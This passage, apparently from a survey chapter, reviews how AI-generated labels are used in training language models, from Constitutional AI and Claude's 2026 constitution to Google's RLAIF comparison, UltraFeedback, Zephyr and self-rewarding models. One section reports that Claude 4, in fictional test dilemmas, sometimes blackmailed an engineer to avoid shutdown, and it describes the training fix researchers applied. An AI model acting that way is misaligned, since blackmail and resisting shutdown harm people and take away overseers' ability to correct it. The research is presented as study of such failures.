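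It is less clear whose views the labels then represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for human labellers. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide independent evidence, for example about whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, if they are a representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by their judgements.

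An AI judge applying the company's principles best fits the first role, in which the designers can overrule it whenever they disagree. The judge cannot have the authority of a representative sample, so any such authority would have to come from how people chose the principles. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes, and they thought a wider group should develop any future version.

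Written principles also need interpreting. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with court judges, who must apply general language to cases its drafters never foresaw and sometimes find that several readings fit equally well. The principle about a wise and friendly person settles very little by itself, because its application depends almost entirely on the AI judge's idea of such a person, which comes from its training data. An outsider can read the principles to learn what Anthropic asked for, but to learn how the AI judge applied them, someone has to look at the labels and be able to tell whether they are right.

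### The constitution in Anthropic's training since 2023

Anthropic began training its Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023 and has since changed the method considerably. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). A few weeks earlier, it had confirmed that a leaked version was part of Claude's training. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) puts the published text at over 35,000 tokens, about the length of a short book.

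The previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, because Anthropic believes a model that has learned the reasons will better handle situations that no rule covers. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. The same trade-off applies to an AI judge. A long discussion of competing values gives the judge more guidance than a one-line principle does, but makes it harder for a person checking its labels to show that a particular label is wrong.

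Publishing the document at least lets outsiders see what the developer intended. Amanda Askell, the document's main author, told Lawfare that people who see a model behave badly can't always tell whether the developer intended that or made a mistake in training.

AI feedback is still part of the process. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's post announcing the constitution, Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including example answers and rankings of possible answers, which can be used to train later models. The post doesn't give the share of labels that come from Claude or compare its rankings with human ones. People are still involved too. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on crowd workers in its account of training.

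The 2022 condition that the supervisor must stay aligned becomes a practical concern if Claude ranks answers for its successors. Askell and colleagues write that training is still far from perfect and that a given version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. They give this as a reason for Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight. It is also a reason to check Claude's rankings, since a mistaken view in one model could pass into the next.

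A similar gap between what a supervisor should know and what it does know appeared in Claude 4. In tests that placed the model in fictional dilemmas and let it act on its own, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and included no examples of the model using tools.

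Kutasov and colleagues first generated similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to an AI judge, the assistant had behaved well. This reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts by the score of Anthropic's reward model worked even less well. They believe the scores helped little because the reward model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looks like in such situations.

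A later method based on critique and revision worked much better. The team generated conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafted an answer, reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit it more closely. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers reduced misaligned behaviour to about 1%, even though Claude, rather than a user, faced the dilemmas in the tests. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

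This is much stronger evidence for AI revision than the 2022 paper had, because the team removed one step and measured what happened. Claude Sonnet 4 both did the rewriting and improved from it, which also suggests that a model can get more from a written text than from its unaided judgement. Still, the tests looked for blackmail, sabotaged research and attempts to frame someone for a crime, all of which people can recognise as wrong. People also noticed the original failure and designed the remedy. Kutasov and colleagues add that these methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, and that fully aligning a leading model will also require a way to ensure that training rewards are consistent with the constitution.

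## Google's comparison of AI labels with human labels, 2023-24

The Constitutional AI experiment could not show whether AI labels work as well as human ones, because its human labels came from an older project with different instructions. Lee and colleagues at Google ran the cleanest early test of that question, in a paper they posted in 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared, had an AI model compare the same pairs, and trained one model on the human labels and another on the AI labels.

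### Same pairs, different labels

The summaries came from the Reddit project by Stiennon and colleagues, and the version the Google team used had about 92,000 comparisons. For dialogue, the team used Anthropic's public data, with more than 40,000 training pairs each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The AI judge was the Large version of PaLM 2, Google's family of language models at the time. The models being trained and the reward models were all the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. For each task, the model trained with AI labels and the one trained with human labels started reinforcement learning from the same fine-tuned model, which also served as the baseline.

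For summaries, the prompt that worked best defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as written instructions for human raters do. A summary counted as accurate, for example, if it didn't add things that weren't in the post or mix up the people in it. The judge explained which summary was better before giving its probabilities.

The judge compared every pair twice, once in each order, because the order affected its choice. In 18% of summary pairs, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times, nearly always the first, and so preferred a different summary after the swap. If it gives summary A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first but only 40% when A comes second, the average is 55%, which trains the reward model toward a gap of just 0.20 between the two scores. Averaging turns an order-dependent verdict into a weak label, which does little damage in training.

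Human evaluators then ranked the models' answers to new posts and conversations, without ties. Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful instead of ranking them, because many answers were equally safe.

### What the evaluators preferred

The evaluators liked the two trained models about equally. Both models wrote longer answers than the baseline, which can sway evaluators, so Lee and colleagues also estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length. They fitted a curve that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then read off its value where the ratio is 1.

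| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Correcting for length removes more than half of the apparent gain on summaries, but it does so for both models, so the comparison between them hardly changes. The correction is rough, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that the curve captures how length affects people's choices.

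None of the differences between AI and human labels in the uncorrected figures is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two are equal. If the team had used 500 of its 2,000 sets for the head-to-head comparison of summaries, and each set counted as one vote, a result of 50% would be consistent with a true win rate from about 46% to 54%. The experiment rules out a large disadvantage for AI labels on these tasks, but not a small one.

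The team also read summaries from both models and found differences that the win rates don't measure. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age for an author who hadn't given one, while the model trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But when people rated 70 examples blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the two models' scores did not differ significantly.

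Evaluators judged 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. The gap stays about the same after correcting for answer length. Noisy human labels might explain it. A reward model trained on the human harmlessness labels predicted other human labels correctly only 72.1% of the time, against 79.3% for summaries, which suggests that the people labelling harm were less consistent. The measure also doesn't cover helpfulness, so an assistant that refused every request would score 100%.

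The team relied partly on an AI judge to choose which version of each trained model the evaluators would see, and that judge may slightly favour models trained on AI preferences. The team also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but left it out of the main results because neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after accounting for length. The finding that AI labels can replace human ones therefore applies only where human labels already work.

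### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were over ten times cheaper than human ones. Their appendix prices the AI labels at GPT-4's rates, although PaLM 2 wrote them. Each summary prompt had about 830 tokens and each explanation about 61. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written, and each pair needed two passes:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.057$$

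The human price is based on Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words, so each human label would cost about $0.67. At these prices, labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,300 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and setting up the AI labelling, and assumes ordinary raters instead of experts.

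AI prices have since fallen, but the saving now depends heavily on how much text the judge model generates before its answer. The table below applies OpenAI's September 2026 list prices to the same number of tokens.

| Judge | Cost per label |
|---|---|
| People, 2023 | 67 cents |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 5.7 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 2.3 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol, 2026 | 0.45 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna, 2026 | 0.02 cents |

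An explanation of 61 tokens is only two or three sentences. If GPT-6 Astra wrote another 1,000 tokens of reasoning on each pass, a label would cost about 12 cents. That is twice the 2023 figure for GPT-4, and the 2023 price of a human label is only five or six times as much. A developer who wants careful AI judgements on hard material saves much less than the usual comparison suggests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts AI labels at under a cent, but that figure must be for short verdicts or cheaper models.

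*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports actual spending on a simpler task, where the gap in cost per label was even wider. The researchers paid crowdworkers $416, or 8.3 cents per comment, to label whether 5,000 German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. GPT-5.2 labelled almost 26,000 for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. Small classifiers trained on the AI labels outperformed those trained on human labels at roughly a tenth of the cost, with six and a half times as many training labels. The advantage appeared only when the researchers asked GPT-5.2 the same two yes-or-no questions that people had answered. The task was to classify single short comments, not to judge preferences, and people still supplied the test set.

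### How often the judge agreed with people

Lee and colleagues also measured how often each AI judge chose the same summary as the human labeller. Guessing would score 50%. PaLM 2 Large agreed 78.0% of the time, Small 73.8% and Extra-Small 62.7%. With its best prompts, Large agreed with human labellers 69.1% of the time on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness.

The Google team compared the 78% with the 73–77% agreement between people reported by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, and concluded that the AI judge performs well in absolute terms. But the two figures come from different kinds of examples. The Google team kept only summary pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, at either end of a nine-point scale. The OpenAI figures cover pairs at every level of confidence, leaving out only ties.

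People agree more often on clear cases. The OpenAI researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on cases they had discussed. When they wanted cleaner labels for choosing reward models, they set a confidence threshold for each labeller at which they expected 80% agreement with their own choices. A second person might therefore have matched the confident labels at least 80% of the time, which would put the AI judge slightly behind people instead of slightly ahead.

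*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a similar reversal on three benchmarks, including summaries of computer code. AI judges often seemed to do as well as people or better, but people did better overall once the comparison used a matched human baseline and controlled for which examples were selected.

The result also depends on which people supply the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One AI judge's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since their combined ratings were reliable, but they apparently valued different things from the experts.

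Even a perfectly matched comparison could not show that an AI judge is better than people. Suppose each of 100 pairs has a right answer, people choose it in 80, and an AI judge agrees with them in 78. If the AI is right in all 20 cases that people get wrong, it is wrong only in the two other cases where it disagrees with them, so its accuracy is 98%. If it repeats all 20 of their mistakes, its 22 disagreements are further mistakes, so its accuracy is 58%. A flawless judge would agree with people in only 80% of cases, compared with 100% for a judge that copied all their choices, including the mistakes.

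The harmlessness results may be a real example. The AI judge matched the human labels only 72.1% of the time, yet new evaluators found the model trained on its labels more harmless than the one trained on human labels. The judge's disagreements with the original labellers evidently didn't make its labels less useful for training.

Agreement with human labels is still useful for improving an AI judge that is worse than people. Lee and colleagues trained two summary models on AI labels from different prompts. One set of labels agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time and the other 78.0%, and evaluators preferred the model trained on the second set 59% of the time. But the reward model fitted to the first set matched human labels more often than the one fitted to the second (77.9% against 74.2%), so a developer who chose by that score would have picked the worse final model. The team didn't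 draw a general rule from only two models.

### A judge no stronger than its pupil

In the main experiment, the judge was much larger than the model being trained, so the smaller model may have improved partly by learning from a more capable one. A developer with a stronger model can also train the smaller one directly on its answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that after models were trained on GPT-4's answers, adding GPT-4's feedback brought no significant further gain.

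Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge. Evaluators preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when PaLM 2 Large was the judge, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is surprising because the Extra-Small model's labels matched human labels only 62.7% of the time, and in 56% of pairs it picked the same position after the two summaries were swapped.

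This is probably because many of the small judge's errors were noise. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't learn to favour an answer for its position in a pair. It can still learn any faint preference for better summaries that remains once the order effects average out. The reward model trained on the small judge's labels matched human choices 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the judge itself, although on a different set of examples.

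The same small model did better still when it scored answers directly from 1 to 10, without a reward model. The team averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than taking the most likely one. If the model assigned 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score would be 7.1. The team then rescaled the result to between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

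On summaries, this model beat the baseline 74% of the time and the model trained through a reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model copies the judge imperfectly and goes out of date, because it learned from answers written before training changed the style of the model being trained. Direct scoring avoids both problems, but the judge has to score every answer produced during training. In the standard method it labels a fixed set of pairs once, so using a large judge costs less.

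For helpfulness, the judge and the model at the start of training were the same checkpoint, or saved version. Evaluators preferred the trained model to that checkpoint 66% of the time. No stronger model was involved, so the improvement must have come from the model's existing ability to recognise a helpful answer more reliably than it could write one on the first attempt. Training made the answers it scored highly more common.

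This result bears most directly on the oversight claim, because a developer of the most capable models has no stronger model to use as a judge. But people decided whether the answers had improved, which they could do because the task was ordinary conversation. If the model were wrong about a drug interaction, it would give high scores to answers that repeated the error, and evaluators without medical training might approve of them too. The experiment shows that a model can improve itself on tasks people can judge. It included no tasks that people judge poorly and no independent reference answers, so it could not show that the model's judgement is reliable on such tasks.

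Lee and colleagues warned that an AI judge's biases could pass into the labels and grow during reinforcement learning. They thought human experts trained to apply strict policies should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Combining human and AI labels

Combining human and AI labels brought no benefit in the Google experiment. The team trained a reward model on both, and the resulting summary model beat the baseline 71% of the time. The figure for human labels alone was 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team suggested that other mixtures might work, such as one with far more AI labels than human ones.

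A more selective mixture of AI and human labels did help in later work. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used the same sources of summaries and dialogue, and directed human effort to the labels most likely to be wrong. An AI model labels every pair of answers, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. Labels at the top fit the general pattern and are mostly right. People check the pairs near the bottom, where the scores barely support the label or favour the other answer. A new reward model learns from the corrections and the trusted labels, and the process repeats.

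A mixture of AI and human labels matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort, and models trained on the resulting data outperformed those trained on human labels alone. At the 2023 prices in Google's appendix, such a mixture would cost about 10 cents per pair instead of 67. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports that people and AI models labelling together matched verified labels more often than people without AI tools did, particularly on objective tasks.

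The ranking finds errors that conflict with the rest of the labels, including some the AI judge made with high confidence. It is much less suited to finding a constant bias. If the judge always prefers effusive answers, the reward model learns the same preference. The biased labels then move to the top of the ranking, where they are treated as correct. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. For 92,000 pairs, that is fewer than 92 labels, which is enough to catch a judge that is applying the wrong criteria but probably not one with a slight bias.

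## GPT-4 as labeller for open models, 2023-24

Researchers outside the big companies had little money for human labels and, unlike Google, no large model of their own to write them, but they could pay to use OpenAI's GPT-4. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) observed that leading companies were training on human feedback while openly released models hardly used it, mainly for lack of data. They used GPT-4 to build a public dataset with nearly three times as many comparisons as the largest human-labelled set they list.

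### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public collections. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models, and had each write an answer. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score and giving its reasons. It read all four answers to a prompt together so that it would apply the same standard to each. The scores yielded 340,025 comparison pairs.

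The average prompt has 185 tokens and the average answer 305. GPT-4 would cost about $11,000 to read each prompt and its four answers once for each of the four qualities, at the 2023 prices in Google's estimate. The grading instructions and written reasons would add to that. Human labellers would charge about $150,000 to go through the same material once, at the rate Google assumed.

A smaller model can learn to imitate GPT-4's verdicts, which makes labels cheaper still. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained open models on GPT-4's judgements of 100,000 tasks. The smallest could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 GPUs, a rate that would cover all of UltraFeedback's pairs in under three and a half hours. Zhu and colleagues report over 90% agreement with GPT-4, more than the 82% agreement between people on a different test. But agreement with GPT-4 is only as good as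 GPT-4's judgement, and GPT-4 changed its scores on most of the tasks when given a reference answer.

Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4 against three students on 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. But GPT-4 and the students differed on coding, maths and logic, so the team asked an expert to work out the right answers. The students' overall tally of wins, ties and losses was close to the expert's, while GPT-4 had apparently underrated the team's own models. The sample is small, but this is one of the few early checks of an AI judge against reference answers.

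The dataset changed how models answered. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on it, together with some human-labelled data, and used the reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model. The chat model's average win rate on three tests, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. Its average score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%.

The best-known model trained on UltraFeedback is Zephyr-7B. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then turned GPT-4's ratings into pairs, taking the answer with the highest average score as the better one and one of the other three, chosen at random, as the worse.

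They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces an answer's score with how far training has raised its probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}\right)$$

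Tunstall and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the formula gives only a 53% chance that the judge prefers A, so training on a label that favours A keeps raising A's probability relative to B's. The whole procedure took two to four hours on 16 A100s and used no human labels.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, ten times larger and trained on extensive human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with an older OpenAI model's, Zephyr's win rate was 90.6%, slightly below Llama 2 Chat's 92.7%. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 is biased towards long answers and models trained on its output.

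They also tried the stages of training separately, with one pass over the data in each:

| Training given to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Imitating GPT-3.5's dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then imitating the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| The same dialogues, then GPT-4's labels | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Most of the score came from imitation. One pass of training on the labels added 0.4 points on AlpacaEval, well within the margin of error, and a modest amount on MT-Bench. The final model was trained for three passes. The third row, where imitating the best answers made the model worse, is weaker evidence than it looks that labels are worth more than examples. Four models drawn from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, so GPT-4 answered only about a quarter of the prompts, and the top-rated answer usually came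 from a weaker model.

UltraFeedback has stayed in use longer than the models it was built for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for choosing which answers to compare. Training on the original pairs raised a model's average score on four tests by 3.6 points, with the largest gain on a newer version of AlpacaEval and none on a test of following precise instructions. *Helpful or Safe?*, presented at a 2026 conference, points out a drawback of the popular binary version of the data, which collapses GPT-4's four separate scores into one verdict. This forces a choice whenever helpfulness conflicts with safety.

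### Teacher and critic

Zephyr learned from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 wrote example answers for it to imitate, and GPT-4, the stronger model, judged pairs of answers. This was common practice because most public collections of example answers dated from before GPT-4. A model could therefore improve in the feedback stage simply because the feedback came from a stronger model than the example answers did.

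Sharma, Keh and colleagues separated the two explanations in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and several open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. For AI feedback, they fine-tuned a model on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts, then applied DPO to the other 90%. For imitation, they fine-tuned it on the teacher's answers to all the prompts. The 10% was enough for a good start, since fine-tuning on more examples had brought little improvement in an earlier trial.

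The experimental setup favoured feedback. Each pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the model in training, which worked better than two from the model in training. The critic, either GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, also judged answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, using the same prompt wording, so models trained on feedback were tested by the model that had provided it.

With GPT-3.5 as teacher and a stronger model as critic, feedback often raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitation alone, though the smallest Llama model gained much less. The researchers then replaced GPT-3.5's example answers with the critic's own. For every model they tried, imitating GPT-4 alone matched or beat combining GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's feedback, and imitating Claude gave similar results. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, its feedback added little or nothing.

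The comparison has two weaknesses. Only AI judges rated the answers, and they tend to prefer answers like their own, which would help a model that imitates GPT-4. The team also tried several learning rates for imitation but only one for DPO, so a different rate might have improved the feedback results. I still find the main result convincing, because the gain from feedback nearly vanished once the teacher was as strong as the critic, and neither weakness obviously explains that.

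A developer who can buy GPT-4's labels can also buy its answers, which changes the price comparison. At 2023 prices, having GPT-4 read two answers of equal length cost the same as having it write one. The grading instructions, any written reasoning and a second pass with the order reversed added to the cost, making a label more expensive than an answer. Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their result to human feedback, since people find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones.

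### Why imitation did so well

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a bandit problem, a simplified setting in which a model picks one of 100 answers, ranked from worst to best, and receives a reward. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, labelled based on the true reward so that the labels have no systematic error.

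The researchers fit a reward model r to those labels and calculate the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{student}}(a) \, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by e⁵, or about 148. Because this factor applies to the student's starting probabilities, an answer the student almost never writes remains rare, and the reward model has seen few if any labels for it. A smaller β would allow a larger shift but would also give more weight to errors in the reward model. Feedback improved the student, but the copy that imitated the teacher received more reward.

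Even a perfect judge is limited by the answers it is given. If some of the student's answers had been better than the teacher's typical ones, training on feedback could have identified and reinforced them, while training on the teacher's answers would have kept the student near the teacher's level.

This explains why GPT-4's labels on weaker answers helped less than GPT-4's own answers. It fits the other results less well. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the pairs contained its answers, yet feedback still added almost nothing. The critic probably chose the GPT-4 answer nearly every time, so the student learned little from the labels that it would not have learned by imitation. The team also swapped datasets between two models. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% with pairs containing its own answers and 47.6% with pairs made using the better Mistral 7B. Mistral reached 71.1% with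 its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. The choice of model to train affected the win rate far more than the quality of the answers in the pairs.

Much of the improvement credited to AI feedback in these open models thus came from GPT-4's greater ability, and the models could also have gained it by training on GPT-4's answers. This is useful to anyone training a smaller model, and it is consistent with the claim that AI feedback provides cheaper labels. It is very little evidence on whether AI feedback provides better oversight, because the strongest model has no stronger model to critique it.

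High-quality preference data can still matter a great deal, improving instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8% in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). This is compatible with the finding that good example answers would have helped as much. The conference version of the Sharma paper adds that AI feedback could also be a cheap way to instil safe behaviour, but its tests of instruction-following did not cover this.

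### A model that labels its own answers

AI feedback could help even the strongest model if judging an answer is easier than producing one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this one of the core intuitions behind preference data, and applies it to AI models as well as people. Sharma and colleagues, however, cite evidence that language models are often better at writing answers than at telling good ones from bad. Lee and colleagues at Google had tested a judge the same size as the model it was training, and their results favoured the textbook's view on ordinary tasks.

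In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested whether a model could keep improving over several rounds of judging its own answers. Their aim was better oversight. They argued that superhuman AI would need superhuman feedback, and that a reward model learned from human preferences and then frozen might never provide it. If the model being trained was also the judge, its judgement might improve along with its answers.

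"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B and 3,200 human-written examples of good answers. The researchers added 1,630 examples of judging, each with a written justification and a score. A model wrote these examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of 5. It scored each answer three times and took the average. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO, unless their scores were equal. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, a much stronger baseline than the one in Zephyr's test.

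| | Seed data only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length (seed model = 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School maths problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model's answers won more often after each round, although no stronger model had labelled them. Its judging also improved without further examples of how to judge. These results support the idea that a model can recognise answers better than those it usually writes.

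The evidence covers only the kind of quality that the evaluators could see. Win rates doubled, but the answers also more than doubled in length. Three of the paper's authors compared each pair of answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them. Like GPT-4, they preferred the later models, but length may have influenced both them and GPT-4. The main test showed no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mostly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

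Human labels also improved the model's judging more than self-training did. Before training on the 1,630 judging examples, the model matched human rankings 65.1% of the time. Those examples added 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-training together added 3.0. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop each stage of training, so an outside model also had some influence. They ran only two rounds of self-labelling and expected the improvement to level off in practice.

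### Whether the gains last

Llama 2 and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, but later researchers have pursued the same idea, mostly in mathematics, where researchers can check whether a model is improving by using reference answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods performed poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

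Other work uses no written judgement. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewards a model when its own answers agree. If the model attempts a problem ten times and gets 12 in seven of them, majority voting treats 12 as correct and rewards those seven attempts. At first, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. Later, the model's answers began to shift towards consistency at the expense of correctness, and its performance was at risk of collapsing. Stopping training early helped, as did controlling which problems the model trained on.

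A simplified method analysed in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) helps to explain both the early gain and its limit. There, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Training aims to change the gap between the log-probabilities of two answers by an amount equal to the existing gap. If it succeeds exactly, the gap doubles, which means the ratio of their probabilities is squared:

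$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}\right)^2$$

Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers and the model gives A 60% of the time. Self-rewarding training would raise that to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If A is right, the model has improved greatly without learning anything from outside, but if B is right, its accuracy has fallen from 40% to 4%. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* provides theoretical guarantees for this kind of iterative training, although accuracy improves only if the model already favours the right answer, and further rounds have no effect once it gives the same answer every time.

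Training past that point can also do damage. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared three ways for a model to reward itself on two sets of maths problems, and all three collapsed on both. Majority voting improved results briefly, then accuracy fell to nearly zero as the model settled on answers that were consistent but wrong. Another method rewarded the model for being certain, and the model began repeating itself.

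*Co-rewarding* addresses the problem by making the label less dependent on the answer it rewards. In one version, the model's answers to a rephrased question supply the labels for the original question, and vice versa. Training this way stayed stable on one set of problems but still collapsed on the other. A second version takes its labels from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. These are useful improvements, but all the labels still come from the same model, so a misconception that persists when the question is rephrased would also appear in the labels.

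Reviews from 2026 find a similar pattern across the field. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-training works when the answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades otherwise. They rank checks by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and find that demonstrated improvement follows the same order. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states that current self-improvement "consistently saturates".

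That may be too strong a claim about the best models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders see only what the leading laboratories choose to publish, and a laboratory with a method that kept working would have good reason to keep it private. A more capable model's most common answer should also be right on more problems, so self-labelling should improve it further before progress stalls. But on problems where its most common answer is wrong, becoming more consistent makes it wrong more often.

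*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* suggests mixing in some problems with known answers. This is close to the semi-supervised learning that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. It could keep a model from gradually becoming confident in wrong answers, if someone can supply correct answers to problems as hard as the ones the model labels for itself.

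## What consistent but biased judges can and cannot replace

A model can become more consistent and less accurate at the same time, whether it labels its own answers or a separate model judges them. This matters because greater consistency is one of the claimed advantages of AI labels. Some AI judges do repeat their verdicts almost perfectly, including the wrong ones.

### How often a judge repeats its verdict

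Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four AI judges make the same comparisons ten times. On one benchmark, Arena-Hard, the judges compared ten models' answers to 500 prompts from real users with answers from an early version of GPT-4. Ayyagari kept each judge's version fixed and set its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so in theory every run should give identical verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects quirks of cloud computing, such as rounding differences when a server handles many requests at once, but did not isolate the cause. All four judges ran on Google's cloud, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

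Most of the changes came on close calls. On comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict ever changed between runs, it flipped about 40% of the time, which implies that only about one comparison in eight was affected. This noise mostly averaged out for Gemini. The same models came top in all ten runs, and none went from beating the GPT-4 baseline to losing to it. The Sonnet judges were less steady. Between any two runs, there was about an even chance that the set of models in their top three or top five would change.

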